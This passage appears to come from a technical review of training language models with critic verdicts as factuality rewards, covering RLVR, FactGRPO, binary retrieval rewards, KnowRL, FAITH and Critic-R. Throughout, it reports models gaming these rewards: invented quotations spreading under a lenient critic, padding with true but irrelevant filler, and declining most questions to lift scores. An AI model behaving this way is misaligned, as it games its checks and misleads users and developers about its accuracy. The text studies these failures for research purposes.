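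The citation audit in *L-MARS* (2025), a legal research system, reduced errors about which source a claim came from but not unsupported claims, which made up 36% of the total. An exact rule finds only the errors its author anticipated, so passing every rule is weak evidence that an answer is right.

The argument also applies less to critics that have outside evidence, because a document can correct a misconception that both models share. SAGE's searches reduced false agreement from more than 60% to just over 20%, and human reference answers helped critics most on questions they could not answer themselves. But a critic that still accepts a fifth of wrong answers should not make the final decision where mistakes could do serious harm.

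A system can also combine exact checks with a critic, but the benefit depends on how it does so. Accepting an answer if either one accepts it, as Ma and colleagues did, can reduce the critic's false rejections but not its false agreement. To reduce false agreement, the system must reject answers that fail the exact check even when the critic accepts them, for example any answer that quotes a sentence missing from its source.

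## Training answering models and retrievers on the critic's verdicts

A false agreement rate measured on a fixed set of answers can mislead once the verdicts become rewards, because the answers then change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) writes the goal of such training as maximising

*J* = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)],

the average of *R* over questions *x* and sampled answers *y*, where *R* is 1 if the critic accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. *J* is therefore the probability of acceptance. Whether an answer is right affects it only through the critic's verdict.

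### How a rare error can become the usual answer

Suppose an answering model gives right answers 70% of the time, ordinary wrong answers 29% of the time, and wrong answers backed by an invented quotation 1% of the time. The critic accepts 80% of the right answers, 20% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of those with an invented quotation. In each round of training, the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to its acceptance rate. These figures are hypothetical, and real training is less regular.

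| Round | Right | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, with quotation | Share the critic accepts | False agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 63% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 97% | under 1% | 3% | 80% | 91% |
| 10 | 93% | 0% | 7% | 81% | 95% |
| 20 | 69% | 0% | 31% | 85% | 95% |
| 30 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 91% | 95% |
| 40 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 94% | 95% |

The model improves greatly over the first four rounds of training, then slowly deteriorates. The share of accepted answers, which is all a developer without labels can see, keeps rising. The critic doesn't change, but its false agreement rate quadruples because training eliminates the wrong answers it can catch, leaving only those it mistakenly accepts.

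The quotations come to dominate only because the critic accepts them more often than it accepts correct answers. If it accepted both 80% of the time, the quotations' share would level off at 1.4%.

Real training runs have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a critic gave yes/no rewards for mathematics answers. Five of ten runs collapsed, and 88% of the critic's false agreements were on empty outputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a small programming model on 250 tasks whose weak tests accept certain wrong programs every time. The model's tendency to write those programs stayed flat, and the model improved overall.

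*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. They kept the checker's error rate constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average.

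The pattern arises because all the problems share the model's weights. An update that makes "37" more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on the others too, and updates from problems where the checker rejects "37" have the opposite effect. A version with separate weights for each problem did not show this pattern.

If language models behave similarly, a critic that trusts any quotation is more dangerous than one that makes the same number of unrelated mistakes. The answer containing "python" that ruined one of Egashira and colleagues' runs passed the checker on every problem. Which errors a developer fixes first would also matter. In Li, Pandey and Chen's experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

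### Rewarding supported claims

Critics with search can supply rewards for long answers, which have no single right answer to compare with. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way, using the claim checker VeriScore to count each answer's supported claims, *F*, and total claims, *T*. A correctly formatted answer then earns

*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*,

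where *B* is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. A malformed answer earns −1. Other researchers call the method FactGRPO.

The reward includes a relevance term because the model strayed from the question in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, then offered to explain immigration law instead and did so at length. The table shows results for different versions of the reward, averaged over six test sets. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers.

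| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision produced the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it had added general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question. The critic may have made no false agreements here, since a claim about immigration law can be well supported even if it doesn't help answer the question. A more accurate critic would not fix this, because the reward measures only whether each claim is true. No human raters checked these results.

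### Rewarding the absence of contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their critic compares the whole answer with passages from up to ten stored web pages. The reward is 1 if the critic finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so a single wrong date can reduce a long answer's reward to 0.

This reward encourages a model to leave out doubtful claims. If the critic had an independent 5% chance of finding a contradiction in each claim, an answer with 30 claims would earn the reward 21% of the time, and one with 14 claims 49% of the time. After training, the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

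On PopQA's short questions, where the prompt allowed "I don't know", wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of questions. The model declined to answer 55%, which leaves about 18% answered correctly, down from about 20%. So the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore's score as the reward. On long answers, this cut the share of unsupported claims from 61.9% to 40.6%, almost as low as with the binary reward (37.5%). But it also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the binary reward lowered it only to 53.9. The VeriScore reward lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added, so this comparison doesn't show that the binary reward is better than their full reward.

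The binary reward has a serious gap because the critic is instructed to give full marks to information that the documents neither support nor contradict. An invented detail about an obscure person can therefore earn the reward if no page mentions it. The improvement in biographies is reassuring, because that test counted only supported claims as correct. But the improvement may not carry over to subjects with little web coverage, since the researchers dropped training questions for which they found fewer than three documents.

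### Short, evasive and padded answers

The table compares FactGRPO's precision term with the binary reward for invented answers to a request for a biography of a little-known painter. It assumes that the critic makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Supported claims | FactGRPO's precision term | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with three false dates | 12 of 20 | 0.57 | 0 |
| One correct sentence | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
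| "I don't know" | None made | 0 | 1 |
| True facts about painting in general | 20 of 20 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Invented details that no page mentions | 0 of 20 | 0 | 1 |

In FactGRPO, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add 1 to *T* to avoid dividing by zero. This also discourages very short answers, because it halves the precision term for an answer with a single correct claim. The reward is zero for admitting ignorance and highest for padding. In their main version, the relevance term adds at most 0.1, which would raise the detailed answer's reward to 0.67, still well below the padded answer's.

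The binary reward is the same for the last four answers. A separate penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the model informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model earned its reward by giving short, uninformative answers.

Training can also reward evasion directly. KnowRL, a method for short questions, gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model is right with probability *p*, its average reward for answering is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two-thirds.

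*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested KnowRL's published model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The model declined to answer 93% of them, compared with 10% for the model it started from, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its official score still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that score leaves out the questions a model declines.

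### Five factuality methods under the same conditions

Amatya and colleagues reran five methods. Two of them, FLAME and FactAlign, train on answers that a critic scored beforehand, much as FenCE did. The other three, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, use reinforcement learning.

Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in its original setting and could not fully reproduce any method's published results. FLAME made biographies more factual, as its paper reported, but it also made the model less helpful, contrary to the paper's claim. FactAlign's published model outperformed the model it was trained from, but the version that Amatya and colleagues retrained without part of the original data did not.

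They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training only a small set of added weights. GPT-4o graded 1,000 answers to SimpleQA questions and 817 to TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. VeriScore checked the long answers, which were biographies and replies to general factual requests from the Alpaca-Fact set.

| Method | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: claims supported | Alpaca-Fact: claims supported |
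|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 10.1% |

None of the improvements in this table is statistically significant. FAITH has the highest figure for biographies only because its biographies were about three words long and contained 0.6 claims on average. When Amatya and colleagues counted only relevant claims, FactGRPO made a small but significant gain on biographies in a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

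FactGRPO's gain on SimpleQA, from 0.034 to 0.052, came with a much larger increase in wrong answers. The untrained model attempted 188 questions and got 154 wrong. FactGRPO's model attempted 586 and got 534 wrong, so it gave 18 more right answers and 380 more wrong ones.

This and the large drops on TruthfulQA come mainly from the supervised stage that begins both methods, rather than from the rewards. When Amatya and colleagues tested the models after that stage alone, FactGRPO's model already scored 5.4% on SimpleQA and 23.6% on TruthfulQA, and FAITH's scored 16.5% on TruthfulQA. Reinforcement learning hardly changed these figures. FAITH's supervised stage trains on very short reference answers, which also explains the three-word biographies.

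### Filler in FactGRPO's answers

The replication provides better evidence about what FactGRPO rewards. The reward rose with the number of filler claims, which the evidence supports but which don't address the question. When the model had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it described what garden designers do and named some famous ones, and the precision term was 0.93. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it wrote about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

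Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest rate among the methods that wrote long answers, where the highest was 46%. The replication therefore shows that padding can raise the reward, but not that this training run increased padding. The drop in preferred answers in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' own experiments is stronger evidence that a model can learn to pad.

The test of FactGRPO was also weak. It used 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and the average reward barely moved. Each method had only one run under the common conditions, except FactGRPO, which was repeated with the relevance term that the first run had left out. A full-length run might reproduce more of the published gain or more of the padding.

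VeriScore rarely accepted unsupported claims. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, and where their labels matched, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. False rejections may therefore partly explain the low precision figures.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) also reran the VeriScore and binary rewards as baselines for their own method. On a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and to 68.1 with the binary one. The scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B changed by less than one point with either reward. Luo and colleagues gave the Llama model an extra supervised stage to teach it to reason, which may account for part of its gain. The choice between these two rewards seems to matter less than the model and the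 rest of its training.

### What FAITH's authors reported

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported much better results than the replication found. Their method samples six answers to each training question and uses them to estimate whether the model knows the answer and whether it answers consistently. It then adds this estimate to the prompt in words. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a value between −2 and 2 that depends on the estimate.

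As the formula is written, that second value is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't make declining more attractive than guessing. This may partly explain why FAITH's model almost never declined a question in the replication.

Llama-3-8B's average precision on three question sets, meaning the share of right answers among questions the model is thought to know, was 61.5% after ordinary supervised training and 74.3% with FAITH. FAITH's supervised stage alone reached 72.3%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 73.8%. The last half-point came from a separate retrieval model, which is given three Wikipedia passages and may revise the answer.

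Dong, Wu and colleagues report that 87% of the changes this retrieval model made to answers on TriviaQA were successful corrections. The figure doesn't count the wrong answers it left unchanged. Precision on TriviaQA rose only from 83.0% to 84.2% with Llama-3-8B, so the retrieval model probably changed few answers. On SciQ, its successful corrections did not outnumber its harmful changes, and with Mistral-7B it lowered precision from 83.7% to 81.4%.

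These results don't directly contradict the replication. Amatya and colleagues left out the retrieval model because its data was unavailable during their runs. Their common test also started from a model already trained to follow instructions. Dong, Wu and colleagues started from one without that training, which had more to gain from practice at answering questions. When Amatya and colleagues repeated FAITH's original tests, reinforcement learning added an average of 0.3 points across four question sets, compared with 1.2 in the published results.

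### Training the retriever instead

A critic's feedback can also improve the search program that supplies the evidence. Alam, Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Critic-R*, used it to train a retriever for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia several times. The procedure is as follows:

1. The agent writes a query, and the retriever returns passages.
2. The agent reads the passages and writes down its reasoning about them.
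3. A critic, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the question, query, passages and reasoning, and decides whether the passages gave the agent what it needed.
4. If they did not, the critic rewrites the query and the search instruction, and the retriever tries again. The system allows two such refinements.

Passages that the critic accepts become positive examples and those it rejects become negative ones, so nobody has to label passages by hand. Alam and colleagues kept only attempts that ended in a correct answer, which left about 11,000 searches with both kinds of example and 67,000 with only positive ones.

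The retriever compares queries and passages as lists of numbers. For a query *q* with an accepted passage *z*⁺, training minimises

−log [exp(sim(*q*, *z*⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(*q*, *z*)/τ)],

where the sum covers the accepted passage, the rejected ones and passages from other queries, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. This moves the query closer to the accepted passage and away from the others.

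The table shows the share of questions the agent answered exactly right with each retriever, without the critic's help during the test. Stella is the retriever the training started from, and Agentic-R is one that other researchers trained together with a search agent. Bamboogle's questions require facts from more than one page.

| Retriever | Bamboogle, one passage | Bamboogle, five passages | Average of four sets, one passage |
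|---|---|---|---|
| Stella | 0.352 | 0.512 | 0.347 |
| Agentic-R | 0.424 | 0.496 | 0.367 |
| Trained on the critic's feedback | 0.448 | 0.528 | 0.379 |

Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so with one passage the trained retriever's lead is 12 questions over Stella and three over Agentic-R. The trained retriever leads Agentic-R by about one point on the average over four sets, which is better evidence. Adding the critic's refinements during the test raised the trained retriever's Bamboogle score to 0.480.

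Much of the useful feedback came from the agent. When Alam and colleagues hid the agent's reasoning from the critic while collecting examples, the retriever's average across the four sets fell from 0.379 to 0.361. This dependence could lead to false agreement, with the critic approving a misleading passage because the agent accepted it. Keeping only attempts with right answers removes many such cases, but not those where the passage was useless and the agent could already answer without it. Alam and colleagues did not measure how often the critic approved a bad passage.
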